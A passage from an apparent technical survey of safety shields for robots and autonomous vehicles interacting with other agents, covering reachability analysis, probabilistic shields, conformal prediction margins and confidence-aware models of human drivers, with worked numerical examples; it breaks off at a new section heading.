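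*Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) proposes another remedy, which keeps the pairwise value functions and adds an optimisation that decides which vehicle has to avoid which. Three vehicles form three pairs, so each vehicle can take responsibility for one pair, and the method guarantees safety. Four vehicles form six pairs, more than one each, and the guarantee no longer holds, though the method still did better in simulation than plain pairwise avoidance. It suits a fleet whose vehicles all follow the assignment. In the aisle, one of the carts would have to back away from the robot, and a shield that treats the carts as adversaries cannot count on that.

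### Learned value functions

Researchers train neural networks to approximate V without a grid. One method, DeepReach, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs condition at sampled states, so the computation needed depends more on how complicated V is than on the number of dimensions. Borquez and colleagues used it for a six-dimensional rocket-landing problem, where training took about two hours on a single graphics card.

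But the network's output is only an estimate. If it gives a positive value to a state inside the true tube, the shield lets the agent enter a state it may be unable to escape. The shield also uses the slopes of the value function to choose its emergency action, and these can be wrong even where the value is right. Ganai and colleagues stress that someone has to verify that a learned function really solves the equation. Borquez and colleagues tested their network on sampled states to bound its error with high confidence. This guarantee is weaker in a game, because an adversary can steer towards the rare states where the error is larger.

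In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) try to reduce errors at the edge of the tube, where they matter most. Random samples rarely include states there, so they use optimal control theory to calculate paths that only just stay safe and add these to the training data. They built a shield for a car driven at the limit of its grip, whose state takes at least eight numbers to describe. The network learned faster and failed less often than with ordinary sampling, and the shield needed about 3 milliseconds per decision.

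In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) used no equations of motion. Their network learned a safety value for each combination of state and action by trial and error in a racing simulator. In a study with 83 drivers, the shield improved safety compared with no assistance. It was at least as robust as a conventional last-moment shield, and drivers felt more in control with it.

Neither of these racing shields solves the game described above. Their equations maximize over the driver's own actions but don't minimize over anyone else's, so they offer no protection against an adversary, even with a perfect network. The survey by Ganai and colleagues shows the same pattern in earlier work. The largest system it lists with a purely adversarial disturbance has 10 dimensions, while one with no disturbance has 112.

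Some researchers also train the adversary. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to keep the system safe and another to break it. The paper proves that this procedure finds the largest possible safe set when there are finitely many states and actions. The neural version only approximates the procedure. It had no safety violations against learned adversaries in standard control tasks, but a stronger adversary than the one used in training might still have found a weakness. Oh and colleagues point to methods that treat a learned controller as untrusted and check its proposed escape while the system is running, which can restore a guarantee for that particular escape.

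### When the worst case is not safe

A shield built for the worst case can still fail, because the worst case covers only the other agents' actions. The calculation assumes that the shielded agent will perform as well as expected. In the two-car example, suppose a wet road reduces the follower's braking from 6 to 4 m/s² while the car ahead still manages 8. The shield begins to brake at a gap of 18.75 m, as designed, and the cars collide about three seconds later at a closing speed of 12 m/s. A shield designed for the wet road would have started braking at 56.25 m. Setting the other agent's limits too low causes the same kind of failure.

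An agent that the sensors miss is not part of the state. If a forklift is hidden behind a rack, the shield computes the value of an empty aisle and lets the robot go. The designer can assume that a forklift is waiting around every blind corner, but the robot then has to slow down at all of them. Leung and colleagues avoided this problem in their virtual-car trials by giving the robot car perfect information about the other one.

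The guarantee also applies only if the encounter starts in the safe set. It may start outside that set if someone switches on the shield in heavy traffic, or if a car that the model left out pulls in from the next lane. If that car arrives 10 m ahead at 25 m/s while the follower is doing 30 m/s, the value drops to −26 m. Borquez's override rule covers only positive values and zero. A designer can extend it by using the same emergency action for negative values, but that action is chosen to give the largest possible distance, which does not always produce the gentlest crash.

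The strongest argument for the method is that it doesn't depend on the other agent's motives. The proof applies equally to a driver who is drunk, looking at her phone or trying to cause a crash, provided the car stays within its physical limits. Engineers can measure those braking and steering limits on a test track, but not a stranger's intentions. The proof also stays valid while other agents learn, as does any proof based on a fixed list of moves. Because the shield intervenes only inside the tube, it works with any planner, including one that predicts other drivers badly.

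How disruptive this protection is depends largely on how much room there is. Aircraft in open sky can stay out of each other's tubes almost all the time, which helps explain why Mitchell and colleagues had only three false alarms. Two cars in neighbouring lanes are much closer together than their tubes allow, even when both drivers behave perfectly. An earlier version of the test-car study, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), acknowledges that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic.

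## Using learned predictions of what others will do

The tubes around two cars in neighbouring lanes are wide because they allow for swerves that drivers rarely make. A designer can train a model on recordings of traffic, which show how rare these swerves are, and use it to decide which actions the shield should guard against. The shield's guarantee then depends on the recordings as well as on physics. Some models start from a guess at what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it. Simpler ones only count or extrapolate what agents have done before.

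### Blocking actions by their risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, built their model by counting. They watched each of the other agents on small maps and recorded which path it took. They also noted roughly where the shielded agent was at the time, using zones such as near or far and north or south. If h(e, c) is the number of times an agent took path e while the shielded agent was in zone c, the estimated probability is

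B(e | c) = h(e, c) / (total of h for all paths from the same place, in zone c)

If a forklift driver entered the aisle in 3 of the 300 steps recorded while the robot was near, the estimated probability of entering is 1 percent per step. The zones are defined relative to the other agent, so the same counts also work on larger maps.

These probabilities replace the adversary in the game. Let rₖ(s, a) be the lowest achievable chance of reaching an unsafe state within k steps if the agent takes action a in state s. Software computes it from the shorter horizon:

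rₖ(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of rₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

An unsafe next state counts as 1, and r₀ is zero for every other state. The deletion procedure for the aisle rejected an action if any move by the opponent led out of the set. This calculation instead weights each move by its probability.

The shield then compares each action with the safest one available. It allows action a if δ · r(s, a) is no larger than the smallest r in that state. The designer picks δ between 0 and 1. Suppose waiting at a crossing carries a 2 percent risk, turning left 3 percent and turning right 10 percent. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows up to twice the lowest risk, so it permits the left turn and blocks the right turn.

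A relative rule always leaves the agent at least one action, even when every action is dangerous. But if one action carries no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that carries some risk. Waiting outside the warehouse aisle carries no risk, so the robot waits forever, as it did in the worst-case calculation. Jansen and colleagues lower δ when an agent stops making progress, but this would help the robot only once δ reached zero and the shield blocked nothing.

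The shield was tested during 300 training episodes of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The shield looked ten steps ahead.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

In a simulated warehouse with several forklifts, the success rate was 16 percent without a shield. It rose to 31 percent when the shield covered the two crossings nearest the exit and to 71 percent when it covered eight.

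Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results against three and four ghosts to the horizon, since ten steps are too few to avoid being surrounded. Their shortcut for large maps may also have contributed. They computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results, but the safest escape from one ghost can lead straight to another, as with the two carts in the aisle. The experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, because it had learned from the same kind of ghosts it was tested against.

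Even with a perfect model, the shield does not limit the total risk, because the risks it allows at each step can add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the total risk below a limit and never interfere with an agent that already meets that limit.

The proof uses a small example, adapted here to the warehouse. A dispatcher tosses a coin to send the robot to the left or the right aisle. Each aisle has a careful route and a reckless one that always ends in a collision, and the designer accepts a total risk of 50 percent. An agent that would be reckless in only one aisle meets the limit, but an agent that would be reckless in both always crashes. When the robot arrives in one aisle, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. To stop the agent that always crashes, the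 shield has to block the reckless route in at least one aisle, and so it also interferes with an agent that would be reckless only there and was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues offer several weaker repairs, most of which take the agent's history into account. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as badly as possible in situations that did not arise. In their experiments, it permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in those situations and steps in only once the agent has used up its risk allowance, which gives a weaker guarantee. Their most useful shields reserve the allowance for certain histories, such as those that go left, and build up these permissions from logs or while the agent is running. These shields keep the total risk below the limit and block much less, but reaching that point can take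 a large set of logged histories. All of these guarantees depend on the probabilities in the model, so they may not hold if the estimate of how often the forklift enters is wrong.

### Narrowing the adversary's options

Forecasts can also limit the actions an adversary is assumed to take, instead of replacing the adversary. In *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) sorted driving into six modes: slowing down, driving steadily, speeding up, turning left, turning right and going round a roundabout. They grouped about 4,300 pairs of acceleration and turning rate by mode and drew a rectangle around each group. Each rectangle defined the behaviour assumed in a separate reachability game. They computed a reachable tube for each mode in advance, plus one for a car that may do anything physically possible.

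On the road, a prediction algorithm forecasts the other car's path, and a classifier matches the forecast to one of six modes. The shield then looks up the tube for that mode. If the forecast fits none of the modes, the shield uses the worst-case tube.

Li and colleagues simulated a T-junction and a roundabout, with three pairs of routes at each. Without a shield, the cars came within a metre of each other 55 times. The worst-case shield reduced this to 2 and the forecast-based shield to 4. The forecast-based shield kept the car closer to its planned path in five of the six cases. In one roundabout case, the average deviation was more than a third smaller. In the sixth case, the shield steered the car away from oncoming traffic and up to the kerb, where a separate shield for kerbs took over and pushed it further off course.

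The other car in these simulations followed its forecast exactly. The results therefore show how much room a correct forecast saves, but not what happens when a forecast is wrong. Even the rectangles came from forecasts of how cars would move, so a manoeuvre that the algorithm never predicted could fall outside all of them.

Li and colleagues state the guarantee as the probability of the predicted path times the probability that the path belongs to the chosen mode. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.72. But the first probability is the algorithm's confidence, which may not match how often it is right. Each tube also assumes that the other car stays in its mode indefinitely. When a driver finishes her turn and speeds up, the shielded car may already be inside the tube for the new mode.

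### Setting a margin from past errors

Conformal prediction measures how far a predictor's forecasts have missed instead of relying on its stated confidence. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use it to put margins around the other agents' predicted positions. The procedure works with any predictor.

1. Collect K recorded encounters that played no part in training the predictor.
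2. Run the predictor on each one and measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose ε, the acceptable probability that a new error will exceed the margin.
5. Set the margin C to the p-th smallest error, where p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

If p is larger than K, there are too few recordings and the margin is infinite.

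Suppose a robot has to predict where a forklift will be in one second, and the designer has 99 recordings and wants 90 percent coverage. Then p = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest prediction error, say 0.8 m. The next encounter will produce a hundredth error, which is equally likely to take any place in the order from smallest to largest. In 90 of those 100 places, it is within the margin. This argument still holds if the predictor is bad, but large errors make the margin large.

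A plan over T future steps needs a margin for each step. Lindemann and colleagues split the acceptable probability of a miss, ε, equally, so each step gets ε/T. The chance of a miss at one or more steps is then at most ε, because it cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each step. A finite margin requires (K + 1) × ε/T to be at least 1. For 95 percent coverage over 20 steps, ε/T is 0.0025, so K + 1 must be at least 400.

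| Forecasts that must all hold with 95% probability | Miss probability allowed for each | Fewest recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, one step | 5% | 19 |
| One agent, 20 steps | 0.25% | 399 |
| Five agents, 20 steps, split by agent and step | 0.05% | 1,999 |
| Five agents, 20 steps, largest error at each step | 0.25% | 399 |

The last row uses a variant that Lindemann and colleagues recommend. For each recording and step, the designer keeps only the largest error among the five agents and so doesn't have to split ε between them. The drawback is that all five get the margin of the least predictable one.

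With 399 recordings, p is also 399, so the margin at each step is the largest error in the data, and a single odd recording can determine it. With 1,999 recordings of the same agent, p is 1,995, so the margin is the fifth-largest error, and the four larger ones don't affect it.

The planner adds the margin to the distance it has to keep. If the robot must stay 0.5 m from the forklift and the margin is 0.8 m, it plans to stay 1.3 m from the predicted position. If the robot finds a plan at the start that respects all 20 margins, and follows it, it keeps its distance throughout with at least 95 percent probability. If no such plan exists, the theorem gives no guarantee. This can easily happen with long plans, because forecasts get worse with time. Lindemann and colleagues therefore have the robot replan at each step with new forecasts. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive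 Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds shields from such margins while the agent is running.

### What the 95 percent refers to

The probability is taken over both the recordings used to set the margin and the new encounter, so it does not mean that 95 percent of future encounters will be safe with the particular margin the designer ended up with. For example, with 399 recordings, the margin for a single step falls short of its 99.75 percent target if all the recorded errors lie below the true 99.75th percentile of errors. For independent recordings, the chance of this is 0.9975³⁹⁹, or about 37 percent. In other cases the margin is wider than necessary, and the average coverage across possible sets of recordings meets the target. Collecting more recordings makes the coverage vary less from one set to another.

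The 95 percent is also an average over all kinds of encounters. If 4 percent of forklift drivers are in a hurry and the forecast fails for all of them, the guarantee can still hold. A miss doesn't always cause a collision, so the actual safety rate may be higher, but 95 percent is a weak guarantee for heavy machinery. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a million over 20 steps by the same method, the designer would need at least 19,999,999 recordings.

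The proof requires the errors to be exchangeable, which means that their joint probability does not depend on their order. If someone shuffled the 399 recorded errors together with the new one, the values would give no clue to which was new. Independent encounters from the same source meet this condition, and so do cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although the cards are not independent. Successive positions of a single forklift generally do not, so a minute of video with 600 frames may contain only one usable encounter. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the robot's own movements do not change how the others behave. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) drops that assumption and recalibrates repeatedly as the others react.

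In the abstract of *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) claim "formal safety guarantees with high probability", but they never calculate the probability. They built shields for groups of agents that learn together. Each shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead, and shields merge when agents come close and split when they move apart. If the designer has no model of how the agents move, a neural network learns one from early trial runs. In their proof, they conclude that every action is safe if the model is accurate enough, but they treat errors that build up in the learned model as outside the paper's scope.

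The shielded agents never collided when the shields used the true equations of motion. With a learned model, the safety rate stayed above 90 percent as the number of agents rose from four to eight. This rate appears to be the share of time steps without a collision, so a run with many steps could still include several collisions. The network's task was also easier than predicting unfamiliar agents, because it learned how an agent moves after a given action, and the shields themselves checked which actions the agents chose.

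### When the data are unrepresentative

A forklift driver who enters the aisle in 1 percent of steps has about a 5 percent chance of never entering it in 300 recorded steps. If that happens, the count is zero and a probabilistic shield treats entering as impossible. In an earlier version of their paper, Jansen and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as a way to bound how much data the shield needs. By that inequality, estimating one probability to within a percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 observations, and the shield needs such an estimate for every place and zone.

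A missing action similarly weakens Li and colleagues' shield, because the tube for a mode doesn't protect against actions outside its rectangle. The worst-case tube helps only if the forecast itself looks unusual, not when a driver departs from an ordinary-looking forecast. The conformal guarantee still holds because encounters with rare actions count towards the permitted 5 percent, but the margin may be far too small in those encounters.

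The conformal guarantee also fails when the robot meets a new population of agents. Suppose the prediction errors at one warehouse are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m, so the margin for 90 percent coverage is about 0.9 m. The robot then moves to a site where the forklifts drive faster and the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 2 m. The same margin now covers only 45 percent of the errors, although its nominal coverage is still 90 percent.

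If another agent is still learning, estimates from old recordings can understate how much its behaviour has changed. For example, if a rival robot entered the aisle in 1 percent of 10,000 recorded steps and then learned a policy under which it enters in 20 percent, the pooled estimate after 1,000 more steps would be only 2.7 percent. The prediction errors are also no longer exchangeable, because the newest ones come from a different policy. A learning agent may also discover manoeuvres that no earlier recording contains, and these can fall outside all of Li and colleagues' rectangles.

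The shield's own settings can also lead it into states it was not trained on. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tested learned shields that had trained mostly on states where the system was about to become unsafe. Setting them to intervene earlier should have made them safer, but it did not do so consistently. The paper suggests this was because there were only 50 trials and because the earlier interventions put the shields in states missing from their training data. The experiment involved a single system with no other agents.

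### Calibrating for change

A learned set can also be too large. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) use a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each action. An adversary that can alter these predictions freely will find impossible futures that make every action look dangerous. Seo and Bajcsy therefore allow only futures that stay close to the network's prediction and resemble its training data, and they use conformal prediction to decide how close. The shield then prepares for the worst future in the set. The adversary's limits come from measured errors, whereas Li and colleagues drew a rectangle around the data. On a real robot arm, the shield reduced failures from 44 to 13 percent. The uncertainty in these experiments came from physical causes such as friction and mass, which don't learn or adapt,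 so the result may not carry over to other agents.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction to handle changes in the population, such as changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms. This method widens the margin so that it stays valid for a range of conditions near the recorded ones. If moving to a new site changes the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, coverage can fall by at most 3 points, so a designer who wants 95 percent coverage can calibrate for 98. Over 20 steps, this raises the minimum number of recordings from 399 to 999. But the designer has to assume the 3-point limit, because recordings from the old site cannot confirm it.

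Adaptive conformal prediction needs no such limit, because it adjusts the margin while the system is running. Let αₜ be the miss probability used to set the margin at step t, ε the long-run target and γ a small step size. After each forecast, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(ε − mₜ)

where mₜ is 1 if the last forecast missed and 0 if it did not. With ε = 5 percent and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α from 5 to 4.05 percent, which widens the margin. A correct forecast raises it to 5.05 percent. In the long run the share of misses approaches 5 percent, even if the other agents keep changing. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies the same idea to a learned value function. Its shield takes over at a threshold that moves with the observed prediction errors, which makes some allowance for mistakes in the function.

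The long-run average does not limit the risk in any one encounter. The margin widens only after a prediction misses, and with a heavy forklift the first miss may cause a collision.

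## Modelling others as imperfectly rational

A conformal margin depends on the size of past errors, not their causes. A designer can also start from what the other agent wants. If a forklift driver is heading for the loading bay, the designer can guess her route from that goal, even in a warehouse where nobody has recorded her before. But people make mistakes and take detours, so the model has to allow for actions that don't serve the goal.

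### The Boltzmann model

The most common model of this kind makes better actions exponentially more likely. Let Q(a) be the total reward the driver can expect if she begins with action a. The Boltzmann model gives that action the probability

P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / sum over a′ of exp(β · Q(a′))

where the sum covers all her possible actions. At β = 0 she picks at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best action.

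Suppose she meets the robot at a crossing and gets 2 more units of reward by yielding than by not yielding. The chance that she does not yield is 1/(1 + exp(2β)).

| β | Chance that she yields | Chance that she does not yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | About 4 in a billion billion |

A value of β means little without the rewards that go with it, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

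### From rationality to model confidence

Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient. In an example from *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a person walks around a coffee spill that is missing from the robot's map. Her detour is sensible, but she looks irrational under a model that predicts she will walk straight to her goal. The paper therefore gives β a more practical meaning as model confidence, a running estimate of how well the model explains what she has been doing.

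The robot keeps a weight for each of a few candidate values of β. After each observed action, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that action under that β, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its forecast is the weighted average of the candidates' forecasts. If the robot at the crossing starts with equal weights on 0.1, 1 and 20, the forecast changes as follows.

| Observed so far | Weight on β = 0.1 | Weight on β = 1 | Weight on β = 20 | Forecast chance of not yielding |
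| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 19.0% |
| 1 yield | 22.6% | 36.2% | 41.1% | 14.5% |
| 10 yields | 0.2% | 21.9% | 77.9% | 2.7% |
| 38 yields | Almost 0 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.095% |
| 38 yields, then 1 refusal | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | 11.9% |

The forecast falls below 0.1 percent after 38 yields. A single refusal then eliminates β = 20, under which drivers practically never refuse, and the forecast returns to 11.9 percent. It rises no further because the 38 yields have left almost no weight on β = 0.1. The driver would have to refuse 14 times in a row before β = 0.1 outweighed β = 1.

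Fisac and colleagues avoid this inertia by letting the weights drift back towards equality between observations, so that old evidence fades. Suppose the robot moves its weights 1 percent of the way back to equality after every observation. During a long run of yields, the forecast probability of a refusal levels off at about 0.7 percent, and one refusal raises it to 29 percent. A shield that ignores actions with a forecast probability below 0.1 percent would never ignore a refusal under this rule, so the designer has to choose the rate of forgetting and the cut-off together.

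The 38 yields may not be independent evidence, because at ten observations a second, one slow approach produces all of them in under four seconds.

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with a small quadcopter. The quadcopter planned its path with β fixed at 0.05, β fixed at 10 or the running estimate. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions were about equally safe. When people avoided the spill, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner with the running estimate, but came closer to people with either fixed value. When people walked to a goal that was missing from the model, the distances were similar, but the quadcopter arrived several seconds sooner with the running estimate.

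The planner rejected any path with more than a 1 percent chance of collision. It treated the highest chance at any single moment as the chance for the whole path, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. They rely on constant replanning to correct for this.

### Drivers who think about each other

The walkers in these tests had no robot to react to, and the model assumes that a person ignores the robot. Drivers at a junction do react to each other, which makes prediction circular, because each driver's action depends on what she expects the other to do. The standard solution in game theory is an equilibrium, in which everyone's action is the best response to everyone else's. Computing an equilibrium is too slow for real-time use, so *ReWAM* (2026), which adds game-theoretic reasoning to a learned driving model, uses level-k reasoning instead.

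A level-0 driver follows a simple rule without considering anyone's reaction. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is level-0 and responds as well as she can. A level-2 driver assumes everyone else is level-1, and so on. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions* (2016) gives the example of an obstacle on the road. A level-0 driver brakes hard without thinking of the car behind. A level-1 driver expects the driver behind would also brake hard, perhaps too late, so she changes lane instead. *CHARMS* (2025) justifies the assumption that others think one level less by citing evidence that people are overconfident.

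In the warehouse, the model's prediction can reverse from one level to the next. Suppose a level-0 agent at the crossing always drives on. A level-1 forklift driver expects the robot to drive on, so she yields. A level-2 driver expects the robot to yield, so she drives on. If the designer assumes level 1 and the driver is at level 2, the robot pulls out in front of her. If the designer protects against both levels, the assumed behaviour set contains both yielding and driving on, as it did in the worst case.

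*Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) addresses the risk of picking the wrong level by keeping a weight for each one. The method updates the weights from the driver's actions, much as Fisac and colleagues update β, and requires each plan to stay safe with at least a chosen probability. When the driver does something unexpected, β falls and the forecast becomes vaguer, whereas a change of level replaces one definite forecast with another. If the driver fits none of the levels, the weights still add up to 100 percent, and nothing in the calculation shows that the model has failed.

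It is unclear how many levels a model of traffic needs. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) found that a sufficiently detailed level-0 model captured most of the driving in two large sets of recordings.

Other models limit rationality in different ways. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) keeps the equilibrium but lets each driver make random errors that the other allows for. In simulated turns across oncoming traffic, this improved efficiency by only 1.5 percent over two simpler models. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), drivers consider only a few possible plans. When the simulated drivers considered more plans, collisions with a vehicle cutting into their path fell by between a third and a half. This suggests that people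 sometimes crash because they don't think of the manoeuvre that would prevent it, so it is risky for a shield to rely on another driver finding the best escape.

### Relaxing the worst case for drivers who fit the model

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents a shield that uses the Boltzmann model to narrow an adversary's options. Its model of the human driver is a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which the leader chooses a trajectory knowing that the follower will adapt to it. At a roundabout, a driver in the follower role slows down to let the robot car merge, while a driver in the leader role keeps going and expects the robot car to wait. The shield estimates both the driver's role and her β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20, so it keeps a weight for each of the six combinations.

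At each time step, the shield goes through the following procedure.

1. Update the six weights according to how well each combination explains the driver's last two seconds.
2. Generate a sample of trajectories that she might follow over the next two seconds.
3. Calculate her reward for each trajectory from her speed, comfort, progress, position on the road and distance from a collision. The importance of each factor comes from recorded driving.
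4. Average the probability of each trajectory over the six combinations, and discard those at or below 0.001.
5. Take the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate found anywhere in the remaining trajectories as the driver's limits.
6. Look up the backward reachable tube for those limits, and override the planner if the cars have reached its edge.

Within the limits, the shield still treats the driver as an adversary. If she acts unpredictably, the weight shifts to β = 0.1, the trajectories become almost equally likely, and the limits widen towards the full physical range. The cut-off has to suit the number of trajectories in the sample. With 1,000 equally likely trajectories, each would have a probability of exactly 0.001 and the shield would discard them all.

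Tian and colleagues compared this adaptive shield with a worst-case shield in simulations of a roundabout merge and a motorway lane change, with 20 interactions per test. The modelled driver played the leader-follower game well, and the noisy driver played it with errors. The unmodelled driver held her controls constant, as a distracted person might. The table gives the average overrides per interaction and the improvement in the robot car's reward for speed, comfort and progress.

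| Scenario and driver | Overrides, worst-case shield | Overrides, adaptive shield | Improvement in reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundabout, modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.8% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.3% |
| Roundabout, unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Motorway, modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.3% |
| Motorway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.8% |
| Motorway, unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

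Neither shield allowed a collision, though 20 interactions are too few to measure a small risk. With the modelled driver at the roundabout, the adaptive shield overrode the planner 80 percent less often. (The paper's text gives about 20 percent, which does not match its table.) With the unmodelled driver, the two shields behaved almost identically, as intended. The modelled and noisy drivers followed the same kind of game that the shield assumed, so the reduction in overrides could be smaller with real drivers.

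Tian and colleagues then removed each half of the model in turn. Without model confidence, the shield still estimated the driver's role but treated the game as a fully reliable model of the driver's behaviour. Against the unmodelled driver at the roundabout, it overrode the planner only 11.3 times on average, and the collision rate rose from zero to 25 percent because the driver's actual controls fell outside the limits.

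The second test kept model confidence but replaced the game with a model of a driver who ignores the robot car. The simulated driver still behaved as in the game and made room for the robot car. The simpler model could not account for her slowing down, so confidence in it stayed low. The shield avoided all collisions but overrode the planner 24.7 times, slightly more often than the worst-case shield. The full adaptive shield earned the robot car 29 percent more reward. Model confidence therefore prevented collisions when the model was wrong, but it reduced overrides only when the model included the driver's reaction.

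Tian and colleagues replayed 200 recorded interactions from real traffic and treated one car in each pair as the robot. They compared the adaptive tube and the worst-case tube with a hindsight tube, computed from the controls that the other driver went on to use. The adaptive tube was much closer in size to the hindsight tube than the worst-case tube was, and it flagged far fewer interactions as unsafe. But human drivers still entered the adaptive tube, and even the hindsight tube.

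On average, the adaptive tube was larger than the hindsight tube, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign that it remained protective. However, a tube that is too large on average can still be too small at a dangerous moment. A replay also can't show how either driver would have reacted if the shield had intervened.

### Updating the unsafe set as confidence changes

Tian and colleagues computed a tube in advance for each of various limits. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, wanted to use a neural predictor whose forecasts change with the road layout and the surrounding cars, so a small collection of tubes would fit badly. They trained a single DeepReach network on a range of possible limits, with the limits as extra inputs, which brings the problem to 14 dimensions. The car can then check for a collision in 0.0037 seconds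 whenever the limits change.

Their tube is a forward one, containing every state the other car could reach. The predictor gives a bell-shaped distribution for each control, and the shield divides its variance by β. The forecast is unchanged at β = 1 and about 5.8 times as wide at the lowest value, 0.03.

Nakamura and Bansal tested two scenes chosen because the predictor was likely to fail. In the first, a driver made a U-turn from the far lane as the automated car approached at 21 m/s. With model confidence, the car detected the danger 52 m before the stop line and braked comfortably at 4.2 m/s². Without it, the car detected the danger at 10.5 m and crashed, because it needed 22 m to stop even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s². In the second scene, a driver ran a stop sign. The car detected the danger at 47.8 m with model confidence and at 5.8 m without it, and the outcomes were the same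 as in the first scene.

Tian and colleagues' shield returns to assuming the worst case when confidence is low, but this one does not. For each control, it keeps only the middle of the distribution, a range containing 7.5 percent of the probability. At the lowest confidence, that range widens to cover about 41 percent of the original forecast. The tube is more cautious than these percentages suggest, because it allows for the driver holding an extreme control for the full three seconds. But the lowest β determines how much unexpected behaviour the shield can handle, and Nakamura and Bansal tuned it by hand on the same two scenes.

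*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the original method by simulating 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics card. The new version can update the forecast for one person about 125 times a second. In a 9.6 by 5.4 m room, a robot moved among up to five people at an average of 0.7 m/s.

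At first the forecasts filled most of the free space, and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast movements for anyone standing still, which leaves the robot unprepared for someone who suddenly starts moving. They also report near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. The robot had no worst-case shield behind its planner, and they suggest adding methods based on reachability.

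In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the shield keeps a larger distance when its predictions of people are less certain, and this margin comes with a probabilistic guarantee.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a shield that plans for what it will learn during the encounter. Suppose a car cannot yet tell whether the person ahead is on foot, moving at up to 2 m/s, or on a Segway that can reach 8 m/s. The shield keeps a weight for each type and protects against every type whose weight is at least 20 percent. Its value function depends on the weights as well as the positions and speeds, so the shield can allow an action that will be safe once the person's movements have revealed her type.

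In 1,000 simulated trials against a person trained to cause a crash, this shield kept the car safe in 94.3 percent and let it finish its task in 99.8 percent. A worst-case shield trained in the same way kept the car safe in 77.7 percent and let it finish in 37.6 percent. Its low safety rate is probably due to errors in the network or to trials that began outside the safe set.

The shield depends heavily on correctly inferring the limits of the person's actions. In 475 of a further 20,000 trials, the person acted outside the inferred limits at least once, and 338 of those trials (71 percent) ended unsafely, compared with about 0.5 percent of the rest. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would hold. Turning away about 5 percent of starting states raised the share of encounters Hu could certify as safe from 97.3 to 99.2 percent. The certificate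 applies only to the opponent used in the trials.

### When a different goal looks irrational

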